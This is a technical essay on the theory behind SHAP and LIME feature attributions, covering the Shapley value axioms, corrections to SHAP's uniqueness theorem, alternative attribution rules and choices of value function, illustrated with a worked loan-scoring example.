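# Do SHAP and LIME rest on a theory that can be checked? Criteria, meaning and stability of feature attributions

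## What SHAP and LIME produce

SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. Each takes a trained model and one input, such as a loan application, and returns a number for every feature of that input, including income, savings and postcode. A positive number means the feature raised the model's output, and a negative number means it lowered it. Most readers sort the numbers by size and look at the top few.

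Methods such as SHAP and LIME exist because the most accurate models are often too complex for anyone to read the way they would read a formula with five coefficients. Examples are neural networks and forests of a thousand decision trees. Such a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and returns a number, such as a credit score or a probability of fraud. A user who treats $f$ as a *black box* may feed in any input and record the output, but may not look inside. A *feature attribution* is a list of $d$ numbers $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, one per feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to the one prediction $f(x)$. Sorting the features by score, usually by absolute size, gives an *influence ranking*. Both the scores and the ranking are local, meaning that they describe a single prediction, so savings may rank first for one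 applicant and last for the next under the same model.

### The two tools

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave almost linearly near a single input. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of $x$, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs $f$ on each one. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble $x$ and limiting the number of features to keep the explanation short. The scores are the linear model's coefficients, so they describe $f$ near $x$ only as well as that model approximates it there. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if $f$ is strongly non-linear even near $x$, there may be no faithful linear approximation.

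SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) came a year later. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a baseline plus one fixed amount for each feature present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The methods differ in how they set the amounts $\phi_i$. Lundberg and Lee used a theorem from cooperative game theory, which shows that only the Shapley values satisfy a short list of criteria. SHAP scores are the Shapley values for a game in which the features are the players and the prediction is what they jointly produce. LIME sets the weights in its regression by rules of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee pointed out that with those weights the regression does not recover the Shapley values.

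### Who reads the scores

Ribeiro and colleagues intended LIME's explanations for people who know the subject but not the model. In their opening example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge about flu. Developers can use such lists to find faults in a model. One text classifier distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were atheist posts.

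Their experiments tested this second use by asking crowd workers to choose between that classifier and a version trained on cleaned data. The flawed classifier scored higher on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on fresh web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers who saw explanations of six documents were good at picking the cleaned version, whether the explanations came from LIME or from a crude baseline that deletes words one after another. They did better with LIME, but because the baseline also worked well, only part of the result can be credited to LIME's particular numbers.

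In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then asked 27 graduate students to judge it. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students needed to see where the important patches were, but the exact score of a patch, such as 0.3 or 0.5, made no difference to them.

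Firms also show the scores to staff who decide individual cases, where more depends on the numbers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, 81% of those already using AI used some explainability method; 72% used general feature importance and 64% used Shapley additive explanations. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 practitioners who use language models for tasks such as detecting hate speech and matching résumés to vacancies. Eight mentioned SHAP-based methods and seven mentioned LIME, but only four of the 15 thought their explainability methods met their goals.

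The best evidence on how people use explanations case by case comes from fraud detection and similar risk decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants saw the model's score, a bar chart of Shapley values and a few reasons in words derived from them; in a control condition, they saw no explanation. None of the eight versions of the Shapley value tested made participants' decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. This is compatible with the husky test because a snowy background is an absurd sign of a wolf and anyone who sees it will object, whereas a transaction amount at the top of a fraud chart looks reasonable whether or not the model is right.

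### Coalitions and the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide the gains of a joint venture among its participants. In the standard set-up, given in *Advances in Value Theory* (1990), there is a finite set of players and a characteristic function $v$ that assigns a worth to every group of players, with zero for the empty group.

For a prediction, the players are the features. A *coalition* $S$ is a subset of the features that the method treats as known, while it treats the rest as absent. The *value function* $v(S)$, another name for the characteristic function, gives the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. It equals $f(x)$ when every feature is known and a reference output when none are. The reference output is rarely zero for a real model, so the scores divide up the difference between the prediction and the reference.

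A trained model usually cannot run with missing inputs, so someone has to choose what replaces an absent feature, such as a fixed reference value or values from other people's records. Each choice gives a different value function $v$ for the same model $f$. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they trace much of the disagreement between explanations to it.

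The *marginal contribution* of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in $v$ when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. It generally depends on who is already there. The *Shapley value* deals with this by averaging: let the features join one at a time, note what each adds on arrival, and take the mean over all possible orders. As a formula,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

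where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The fraction is the share of the $d!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features that come earlier and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those that come later.

The sum needs $v$ for all $2^d$ coalitions, which is 8 for three features and over a billion for thirty, so software takes shortcuts. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose procedure, estimates the scores by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. Other versions reduce the computation by using the structure of a particular kind of model.

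### A loan score worked by hand

Suppose a lender computes a score as

$$f = 10 \cdot \text{income} + 20 \cdot \text{income} \cdot \text{savings}$$

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The application form also has a yes/no entry for postcode, which the formula ignores. An applicant has 1 in all three places and scores 30. Take 0 as the reference value for anything absent. Then $v$ is 10 with income alone, 0 with savings alone and 30 with both, and adding postcode never changes it. Three features can arrive in six orders:

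| Order of arrival | Income adds | Savings adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, savings, postcode | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| income, postcode, savings | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| postcode, income, savings | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| savings, income, postcode | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| savings, postcode, income | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| postcode, savings, income | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **20** | **10** | **0** |

The scores are 20, 10 and 0, and they add up to 30, the difference between the prediction and the reference output. Income gets the 10 points that it adds alone. The 20 points that require both income and savings are split equally between them.

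A simpler method removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the prediction. Removing income lowers the applicant's prediction by 30 points and removing savings lowers it by 20, so the scores total 50 for a prediction of 30. The Shapley value counts the 20 points that require both features only once, but it gives savings a score of 10 even though removing savings lowers the prediction by 20.

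Lundberg and Lee tested whether people divide credit in this way. They gave participants a sickness score that was 5 when a patient had either fever or cough, 2 when the patient had both and 0 with neither, and asked how much each symptom contributed to a score of 2. The first symptom to arrive adds 5 and the second takes away 3, so the Shapley value, averaged over both orders, gives each symptom 1. In this task, and in another about sharing prize money, people's answers matched SHAP much more closely than they matched the rival methods. This gives some support to the averaging rule as a notion of fair credit. But the participants knew the rule behind the score and used it to work out the shares. A user of SHAP sees the shares and has to infer the behaviour of a model that nobody has described, which is a harder task that the study did not test.

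### Criteria, meaning and stability

Three questions about scores like these are easily confused. The first is whether the method satisfies stated criteria, for instance that the scores add up and that an unused feature gets zero. Proof can answer this, at least for the exact value. The second is what a reader can justifiably conclude about the model from a high, low or zero score. Answering it requires first deciding what the reader wants to know. The third is whether the ranking stays the same when someone reruns the explanation or changes something that should not matter, which has to be tested by experiment.

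A method can meet the criteria without settling what its scores mean. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a model with two yes/no features. Its output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 3/2 or −1/2, depending on the second. For the input (1, 1) the prediction is 1, and changing only the second feature does not change it. Yet the first feature scores 0 and the second 0.25. The scores are calculated by averaging the output over the possible values of any feature not yet known. Learning the first feature raises this average by 0.25 if it is learned before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is learned after, so the two effects cancel.

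The scores are calculated correctly and add up as they should. But the only feature that can change the prediction by itself scores 0, the same score postcode got in the loan example because the model ignored it. Létoffé and colleagues attribute this to the value function and propose a different one. A defender of SHAP could answer that the score measures an average shift in expectation, which is zero here. The uniqueness theorem can't be used to settle the disagreement because it applies only once a value function has been chosen.

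A method can also be stable without being meaningful, like a program that always ranks features alphabetically. And a change in scores is not always a fault. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of converting numerical inputs into ranges. The model's ROC-AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, changed by at most 0.004, but for most inputs the attribution scores changed by more than the explainer's own noise. KernelSHAP's scores changed more than LIME's under the new encoding but varied less between repeated runs. The scores should perhaps change if the explanation is about the model as it now receives its inputs, but they should not if it is about the applicant, whose income is the same as before.

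A method can be useful without the theorem, as LIME was to the students looking at wolves. They didn't need an exact ranking of features, but a lender who must name the main reason for a refusal does, and the ranking is where SHAP and LIME differ. On the credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the two methods shared eight of their top ten features overall, but the feature LIME ranked first, owning one's home outright, came eleventh under SHAP. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two such explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which criteria one prefers. That seems right mathematically, but it doesn't much help the lender, who still has to tell the applicant whether home ownership was the reason.

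## The four criteria and the theorem behind SHAP

Averaging over six orders of arrival gave the loan applicant's income 20 points, savings 10 and postcode 0. There are other ways to divide the same 30 points, and the usual reason for preferring this one is the uniqueness theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

The theorem is about *games*, which are value functions $v$ with $v(\varnothing) = 0$, so to apply it to a model we first subtract the reference output from every $v(S)$. A *rule* takes any game on the set $N$ of $d$ features and returns $d$ scores, $\phi_1(v), \dots, \phi_d(v)$. The criteria apply to the rule as a whole, and one of them compares the rule's scores in different games, including games that would never arise in lending.

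### The criteria, checked on the loan

*Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the worth of the full set:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i(v) = v(N)$$

For the applicant, 20 + 10 + 0 = 30, as it should.

*Symmetry* requires equal scores for interchangeable features. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$. No two features in the loan formula are interchangeable (income alone is worth 10 and savings alone is worth nothing), so symmetry does not directly constrain the applicant's scores. It does apply to the term $20 \cdot \text{income} \cdot \text{savings}$ by itself, where each feature is worth nothing without the other and the Shapley value gives each 10.

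The *null player* criterion covers features that never change the value when added. If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v) = 0$. Postcode is such a feature, so it scores 0.

*Additivity* links games. For any two games $v$ and $w$ on the same features,

$$\phi_i(v + w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$$

The loan formula is the sum of two terms. $10 \cdot \text{income}$ gives scores of (10, 0, 0) for income, savings and postcode, and $20 \cdot \text{income} \cdot \text{savings}$ gives (10, 10, 0). These add up to (20, 10, 0), the same as scoring the whole formula.

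Shapley originally listed three criteria, because one of them implied both efficiency and the null player criterion. Under that criterion, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the scores of a coalition $T$'s members must total $v(T)$ if $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every $S$. Taking $T = N$ gives efficiency. If feature $i$ is idle, the condition also holds for $N$ without $i$, so the other features' scores also total $v(N)$ and $i$'s score must be zero.

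### Why only one rule is left

The Shapley value meets all four criteria. In any order of arrival, the contributions add up to $v(N)$, so their averages do too. A null player contributes zero in every order. If two features are interchangeable, swapping their places in every order turns one feature's list of contributions into the other's. Each marginal contribution in $v + w$ is the sum of the corresponding ones in $v$ and $w$.

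It is harder to show that no other rule satisfies the criteria. The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, breaks any game into *unanimity games*, which are simple enough that the criteria allow only one attribution for each. For a fixed non-empty set of features $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns a coalition the value 1 if it contains all of $T$ and 0 otherwise.

Every game is a sum of these, each with its own coefficient:

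$$v = \sum_{T \neq \varnothing} c_T\, u_T, \qquad c_T = v(T) - \sum_{R \subsetneq T} c_R$$

where $R$ runs over the non-empty proper subsets of $T$. To find the coefficients, start with single features, where $c_{\{i\}} = v(\{i\})$, and work up to larger sets, each time subtracting what the smaller sets inside have already supplied. Game theorists call $c_T$ the Harsanyi dividend of $T$. It is the worth that the group $T$ produces beyond anything its subgroups produce. In the loan game income has a dividend of 10 and the pair of income and savings has a dividend of 20. The other five non-empty sets have none.

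Now take one piece, $c_T u_T$. Features outside $T$ never change its worth, so the null player criterion gives them zero. Features inside $T$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. By efficiency the scores total $c_T$, which leaves $c_T/|T|$ for each member of $T$. Nothing in this step depends on the size or sign of $c_T$, so the proof needs only that scores add across games. (Sarpong and Commey's version of the criterion also asks them to scale, which is more than the argument uses.)

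Additivity then puts the pieces back together:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

Any rule that meets the four criteria must give these numbers. The Shapley value meets the criteria, so this formula equals the average over orders. For the applicant, income gets 10 plus half of 20, or 20 in total. Savings gets the other half, 10, and postcode gets 0 because it belongs to no set with a dividend.

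### Young's version without additivity

Additivity carries the last step, and it is the criterion that sounds least like a principle of fairness. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, a working paper whose theorem appeared in a journal in 1985, did without it. Young kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two criteria with *strong monotonicity*. Suppose that a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$:

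$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \quad \text{for every } S \not\ni i$$

Then $\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$. If a feature comes to contribute more everywhere, or at least no less, its score must not fall.

The null player criterion follows from the others. If $i$'s marginal contributions are identical in two games, the inequality holds in both directions, so $i$ scores the same in both. In the zero game, where every coalition is worth zero, all features are interchangeable and their scores total zero, so each scores zero. A null player in any other game has the same marginal contributions as in the zero game, so it also scores zero.

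The rest of the proof is an induction on the number of unanimity games with non-zero coefficients. In the loan example, savings plays no part in the piece $10 \cdot \text{income}$, so deleting that piece leaves savings' marginal contributions, and hence its score, unchanged. In the remaining 20-point piece, postcode is null and income and savings are interchangeable, so savings gets 10. Postcode gets 0. Income belongs to both pieces, and by efficiency it gets the remainder, 30 − 10 − 0 = 20. If several features belong to every piece, they are interchangeable and share the remainder equally. No step involves adding up scores from separate games.

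Young's working paper deals only with superadditive games, in which two separate groups never lose by joining. Prediction models often break that condition. In Lundberg and Lee's user study, for example, the sickness score was lower for two symptoms together than for either alone. The theorem still holds for such models because the induction in its proof doesn't need the condition.

Young also pointed out that the proof needs only part of monotonicity, namely that a feature's score depends only on that feature's own marginal contributions.

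### Lundberg and Lee's wording

SHAP's theorem adapts Young's. Lundberg and Lee used three properties, stated for the simplified input $x'$, a string of ones and zeros marking which features are present in the case being explained. Here $f_x(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present.

*Local accuracy* requires $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$. This is efficiency, provided that $\phi_0$ is the output with every feature switched off. If $\phi_0$ were free, it could be chosen to satisfy the equation for any scores $\phi_i$, so the property would not constrain them. *Consistency* is strong monotonicity for models. If feature $i$ adds at least as much to $f'_x$ as to $f_x$ in every coalition, its score under $f'$ must be at least its score under $f$.

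*Missingness* requires that $x'_i = 0$ implies $\phi_i = 0$. It looks like the null player criterion, and several papers treat the two as the same. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) calls the null player condition "missingness". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) states both conditions and calls them equivalent.

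Missingness applies only to features that are absent from the case, such as a word that doesn't occur in the document, whereas the null player criterion applies to any feature that has no effect, even if it is present. The loan applicant filled in the postcode box, so $x'_i = 1$ for postcode and missingness doesn't restrict its score. On a complete form, every entry of $x'$ is 1, so missingness doesn't restrict any of the scores. Splitting the 30 points into 10, 10 and 10 would therefore satisfy local accuracy and missingness, even though it gives a third of the credit to postcode, which the formula ignores.

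Sarpong and Commey use the name for yet another condition, that a feature whose value equals its reference value must score zero. When each absent feature takes one fixed reference value, this condition follows from the null player criterion, because the model's input is the same whether a feature that equals its reference value is present or absent. The condition does not follow when the reference is a set of background records, because the feature may match some of them and not others.

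### The missing symmetry criterion

Young's theorem assumes symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee's does not. They wrote that symmetry was redundant in their setting because consistency implied it, and they gave a short argument in their supplement. The argument is wrong. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand.

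An attribution method can use one fixed order of the features for every model and input. Starting from the full input, it switches off the present features one by one in that order and gives each a score equal to the resulting drop in output. Features that were already absent get zero, so missingness holds. The drops add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the reference output, so local accuracy holds. Each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions, so if all of those rise or stay the same, the score also rises or stays the same, and consistency holds.

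A model with two features might output 3 when both are on, 1 when only one is on, and 0 when neither is. The features are interchangeable, yet this rule gives 3 − 1 = 2 to the one that goes first and 1 − 0 = 1 to the other. The Shapley value gives each 1.5. So at least two rules have Lundberg and Lee's three properties, and their uniqueness theorem is false as stated. Van Batenburg traces the error to a step in the supplement that swaps two features $i$ and $j$, which is valid only if symmetry is already assumed.

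Van Batenburg's rule at least gives null players zero, but without symmetry even that is not guaranteed. A rule could compute the Shapley values for every complete loan form and then always move 5 points from income to postcode, even if the model ignores postcode. The applicant's scores would become 15, 10 and 5. This would be an absurd way to explain a loan decision, but it satisfies all three properties. The total is still 30, no feature is missing, and the shift is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between two models.

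There are two further faults in the published statement. One is in the formula, which takes the weights from the classical version but pairs them with the wrong coalitions. Van Batenburg tests it on three features of which two are present, with an output of 0 when nothing is on, 2 when exactly the two present features are on and 1 otherwise. The printed formula gives the present features ½ each, which explains only half of the output of 2. (When every feature is present it fails outright, since the weight for the full coalition contains the factorial of −1.) This looks like a slip in indexing, because Lundberg and Lee print the classical formula correctly earlier in the same paper. The repaired weights, with $A$ for the set of present features, are

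$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A,\; i \in S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(|A|-|S|)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[f_x(S) - f_x(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

The other fault appears once symmetry is restored. If symmetry covers all features, present or absent, it conflicts with missingness. Take two features, only the first of them present, and let the output be the number of features present. The features are interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal scores. Missingness gives the absent feature zero, so the present one must also get zero. But the scores must add up to the output, which is 1, so no rule can satisfy all of these criteria.

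Van Batenburg therefore restricts symmetry and consistency to the features that are present. By the repaired theorem, the Shapley value given above is the only explanation that satisfies local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency. The proof turns each model into a game on the present features, $v(S) = f_x(S) - f_x(\varnothing)$, shows that every property of an explanation matches a property of a rule for games, and then applies Young's result. It assumes that different coalitions always produce different model inputs, so that every game comes from some model. This assumption fails when one of an applicant's entries equals its fixed reference value, and the proof as written doesn't cover that case.

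This doesn't change any exact SHAP scores, but it changes the argument for them, because symmetry is now an assumption that needs defending rather than a consequence of the other properties. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and Sarpong and Commey (2026) still repeat the old three-property theorem.

### Why should scores add across models?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, object that the sum of two games has no particular meaning. They quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called additivity mathematically convenient and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" (symmetry and the null player). A user wants an explanation of one model, and it isn't obvious why that explanation should be constrained by what the same method would produce for two other models.

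To show what additivity excludes, Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that gives null players zero and divides the total equally among everyone else. Under this rule, the loan applicant would get 15 for income, 15 for savings and 0 for postcode. The rule is efficient and symmetric and respects null players, but it is not additive, because scoring the two halves of the formula separately and adding the results gives 20, 10 and 0.

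They concede that this rule would be useless for a linear model. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$ and the features are independent, the Shapley score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - E[X_i])$, its coefficient times its distance from the average. Most people would call that the right answer, but the equal split gives every active feature the same number.

They object that the Shapley value does no better on products. Suppose a model multiplies its $d$ inputs, which are independent with mean zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value and each feature receives $f(x)/d$. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature receives ½, although the first input is a hundred times as large as the second.

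Additivity doesn't cause that result, though. All the features in this game are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency alone determine the scores, and Kumar and colleagues' own non-additive rule gives the same halves. Objections to the result are better directed at symmetry, or at a value function that records only that all the inputs are needed.

There are better arguments for additivity than convenience. One is that some models are built by adding or averaging other models. A random forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, and additivity guarantees that the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores. Without this property, explaining the forest as a whole could give different scores from explaining each tree and averaging the results.

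Young's theorem is a stronger reply. If we accept efficiency and symmetry, and agree that a feature's score should depend only on its own marginal contributions, additivity follows. Anyone who keeps efficiency and symmetry but rejects additivity must therefore let a feature's score depend on something other than its own marginal contributions. The equal split does this. Savings makes the same marginal contributions in the full loan formula as in the 20-point term alone, but the equal split gives it 15 points in the first and 10 in the second. The extra 5 points are credit for something that income does alone.

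The worry about irrelevant games is also less serious than it seems, because *Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) proves that the criteria need to hold only for the game at hand, its subgames, and the sums and differences of these. A subgame is the same game with some features permanently switched off. For example, the 20-point piece of the loan game is the full game minus the subgame in which savings is never available. A sceptic who refuses to compare the lender's model with unrelated models can therefore still follow the proof using only partly disabled versions of that model, but must accept that scores for these versions can be added and subtracted.

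Additivity limits how we can explain models that return several numbers at once, such as a probability for each of ten diagnoses. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) extends the classical criteria directly to such models and finds that explanations which treat the outputs jointly cannot satisfy them. The paper defends this direct extension on the grounds that it preserves the normative meaning of the original criteria. It accepts that one could choose other criteria, but only by leaving Shapley's framework.

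### Why should causes and effects count alike?

The objection to symmetry is based on knowledge that the game may leave out, such as which feature causes another. Suppose income causes savings, and every applicant in the lender's population has either both the income and the savings or neither, with half the applicants in each group. The average prediction is then 15, and our applicant's is 30. Suppose also that the value function fills in an absent feature from the known ones, so that learning either feature reveals the other. Whichever feature is added first then contributes 15 and the second contributes nothing, so the Shapley value gives each 7.5. Someone who knows that income causes savings might prefer to give income all 15.

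Frye and colleagues proposed in 2019 to allow this. Their *asymmetric Shapley values*, as Kumar and colleagues explain, average marginal contributions only over selected orders, for example those in which causes come before their effects. Here that gives income 15 and savings 0. Restricting the orders also removes an awkward side effect of symmetry. With a value function of this kind, adding an exact copy of feature B to the data changes the score of an unrelated feature A. A's marginal contribution when B is already present has a weight of one half in A's score with two features, and two thirds once the copy is added. If the copy is causally downstream of B and always comes after it, the copy scores zero and the other scores don't change.

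Putting causes first can reduce their credit. In the original loan game, which uses zero as the reference for absent features, the orders that put income before savings give income 10 points and savings 20. Income loses half its credit because the joint 20 points now all go to savings, which completes the pair. The effect of causal order on a ranking therefore depends on the value function used with it.

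Another limitation, according to Kumar and colleagues, is that the scores become sensitive to how much causal knowledge the analyst puts in. Two honest analysts with different amounts of background knowledge will publish different explanations of the same decision. A defender of symmetry can add that the criterion applies only to features with identical effects in $v$. On this view, if the direction of causation matters, it belongs in the value function, where other people can inspect it, and the averaging rule should stay neutral.

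Another argument for treating all orders alike starts from ignorance about the order. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, observe that the uniform distribution over orders has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least about which input comes first. This supports symmetry for an analyst who knows nothing beyond $v$, but not for one who knows that income precedes savings. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* describes SHAP as a prediction updated as the inputs are measured one by one. If the inputs become known in a particular sequence, averaging over sequences that never happen needs a separate justification.

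### What the other rules look like

Each of the four criteria is doing some work. Dropping any one lets in rules that keep the other three, and on the loan example several of them give quite different scores:

| Criterion dropped | A rule that keeps the other three | Income | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Shapley value | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| efficiency | drop in output when one feature is removed | 30 | 20 | 0 |
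| efficiency | Banzhaf value | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| symmetry | average over orders with income before savings | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| null player | equal split among all features | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| additivity | equal split among features with any effect | 15 | 15 | 0 |

The best-known alternative, the *Banzhaf value*, is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions over all $2^{d-1}$ coalitions that exclude the feature. The Shapley value gives equal total weight to each coalition *size*, so a single very small or very large coalition counts for more than a single medium-sized one. The two values agree in the loan example because it involves no interaction among more than two features. For a larger group $T$ with dividend $c_T$, each member gets $c_T/|T|$ under Shapley and $c_T/2^{|T|-1}$ under Banzhaf. If a bonus of 12 points required three features together, each would get 4 points under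 Shapley and 3 under Banzhaf, which would leave 3 of the 12 points unassigned. With ten features that all have to be present, the Banzhaf values add up to only about 2% of the total. Whether this is a defect depends on how much one values scores that sum to the prediction. Critics of efficiency doubt that such scores show what would happen if a feature changed.

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the family that both belong to. A *probabilistic value* is any weighted average of a feature's marginal contributions, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the weights depend only on coalition size, it is a *semivalue*. Setting the weight of $S$ to $1/\bigl(d\binom{d-1}{|S|}\bigr)$ gives the Shapley value. Removing one feature at a time is also a semivalue, with all the weight on the largest coalition.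 Probabilistic values other than the Shapley value give up efficiency, symmetry or both, and some take less computation.

Il Idrissi and colleagues generalise the Shapley value in two other ways, both of which keep efficiency. The *Weber set* contains every rule that averages marginal contributions over orders of arrival with fixed probabilities. It includes the Shapley value, where all orders are equally likely, as well as asymmetric Shapley values and van Batenburg's counterexample, which puts all the probability on one order. The *Harsanyi set* contains every rule that divides each group's dividend among its members in non-negative proportions. The Shapley value is the rule that divides each dividend equally.

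In the loan example, every division in the Harsanyi set gives income its own dividend of 10. The joint dividend of 20 can be split between income and savings in any proportion, so income can score anything from 10 to 30 while savings scores from 20 to 0, and either feature can rank first. All of these divisions are efficient and give postcode nothing, and they are also additive if the proportions stay fixed. Only symmetry requires the even split, which produces the ranking that the lender reports.

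Some alternatives to the Shapley value have a definite purpose. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example about a model's variance, not a single prediction. The model is $X_1 + X_2$, and it ignores a third feature, $X_3$, which has correlation $\rho$ with $X_1$. The Shapley value assigns $\rho^2/4$ of the variance to $X_3$, about 20% when the correlation is 0.9, and reduces the share of $X_1$ by the same amount. Proportional marginal effects, a rule that divides gains in proportion instead of equally, gives $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ shares of ½, ½ and 0 at any correlation, which is more useful to someone looking for spurious features. The example does not show that the Shapley value breaks its own criteria, because knowing $X_3$ helps to predict $X_1$, so $X_3$ is not a null player in that game.

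Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that efficiency is the only criterion an explanation really needs, because it ties the scores to the quantity under study. They treat the choice among efficient rules as a choice of how to summarise $2^d$ numbers in $d$. Efficiency alone seems too weak a requirement, since giving postcode all 30 points satisfies it. The rules they recommend are sensible partly because every member of the Weber and Harsanyi sets also gives null players zero, and most users would insist on that at least as firmly as on the scores adding up to the total.

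### One rule, but for which game?

All of these arguments take $v$ as given, and Lundberg and Lee state that their result holds "for a given simplified input mapping". The four criteria relate scores to a game, but they do not test whether the game describes the model well.

Changing the game is enough to change the loan applicant's explanation. Suppose the reference is no longer zeros but someone with the same income and no savings, who scores 10 under the formula. Income now matches the reference and gets 0, while savings gets the remaining 20 points. The model and the applicant have not changed, and both sets of scores satisfy all four criteria.

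Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that the uniqueness theorem is "meaningless" as a defence of SHAP because the game can be built in so many ways, with such different results. They propose stating criteria for the attribution method as a whole, and they give a uniqueness result of this kind for Baseline Shapley, a version that replaces absent features with fixed reference values. "Meaningless" is too strong, since for any one game the theorem still excludes the equal split, the single fixed order and everything else in the table. But the theorem cannot settle whether the lender should name income or savings as the main reason for the applicant's score, because that depends on a comparison the lender has to choose before the theorem applies.

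## How an absent feature is represented

SHAP has to fill in values for the applicant's savings and postcode to find what income contributes on its own. Researchers have disagreed about which values to use since at least 2019.

### Three value functions

Write $x_S$ for the applicant's values on the features in coalition $S$, and $\bar S$ for the features outside it. The *single-reference* value function takes every absent value from one fixed reference input $r$:

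$$v_{\text{ref}}(S) = f(x_S,\, r_{\bar S})$$

The loan example used this version, with zeros as the reference. The *interventional* value function replaces $r$ with a record $R$ drawn at random from the background data, and averages the output over the draws:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_R\bigl[f(x_S,\, R_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The draw takes no account of what is already in $S$. If the applicant's income is high, the savings still come from anybody. The *conditional* value function draws the savings only from people with the applicant's income:

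$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional one "observational".

The last two agree when the features are independent. Written out for features with finitely many values, the conditional version is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \sum_z f(x_S, z)\,P(X_{\bar S} = z \mid X_S = x_S) = \sum_z f(x_S, z)\,P(X_{\bar S} = z) = v_{\text{int}}(S)$$

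The middle step follows from independence, because knowing $X_S$ then does not change the distribution of the other features. The last step assumes that the background data follow the same distribution as $X$. If any features are dependent, the two functions still agree for a constant model but differ for some other models.

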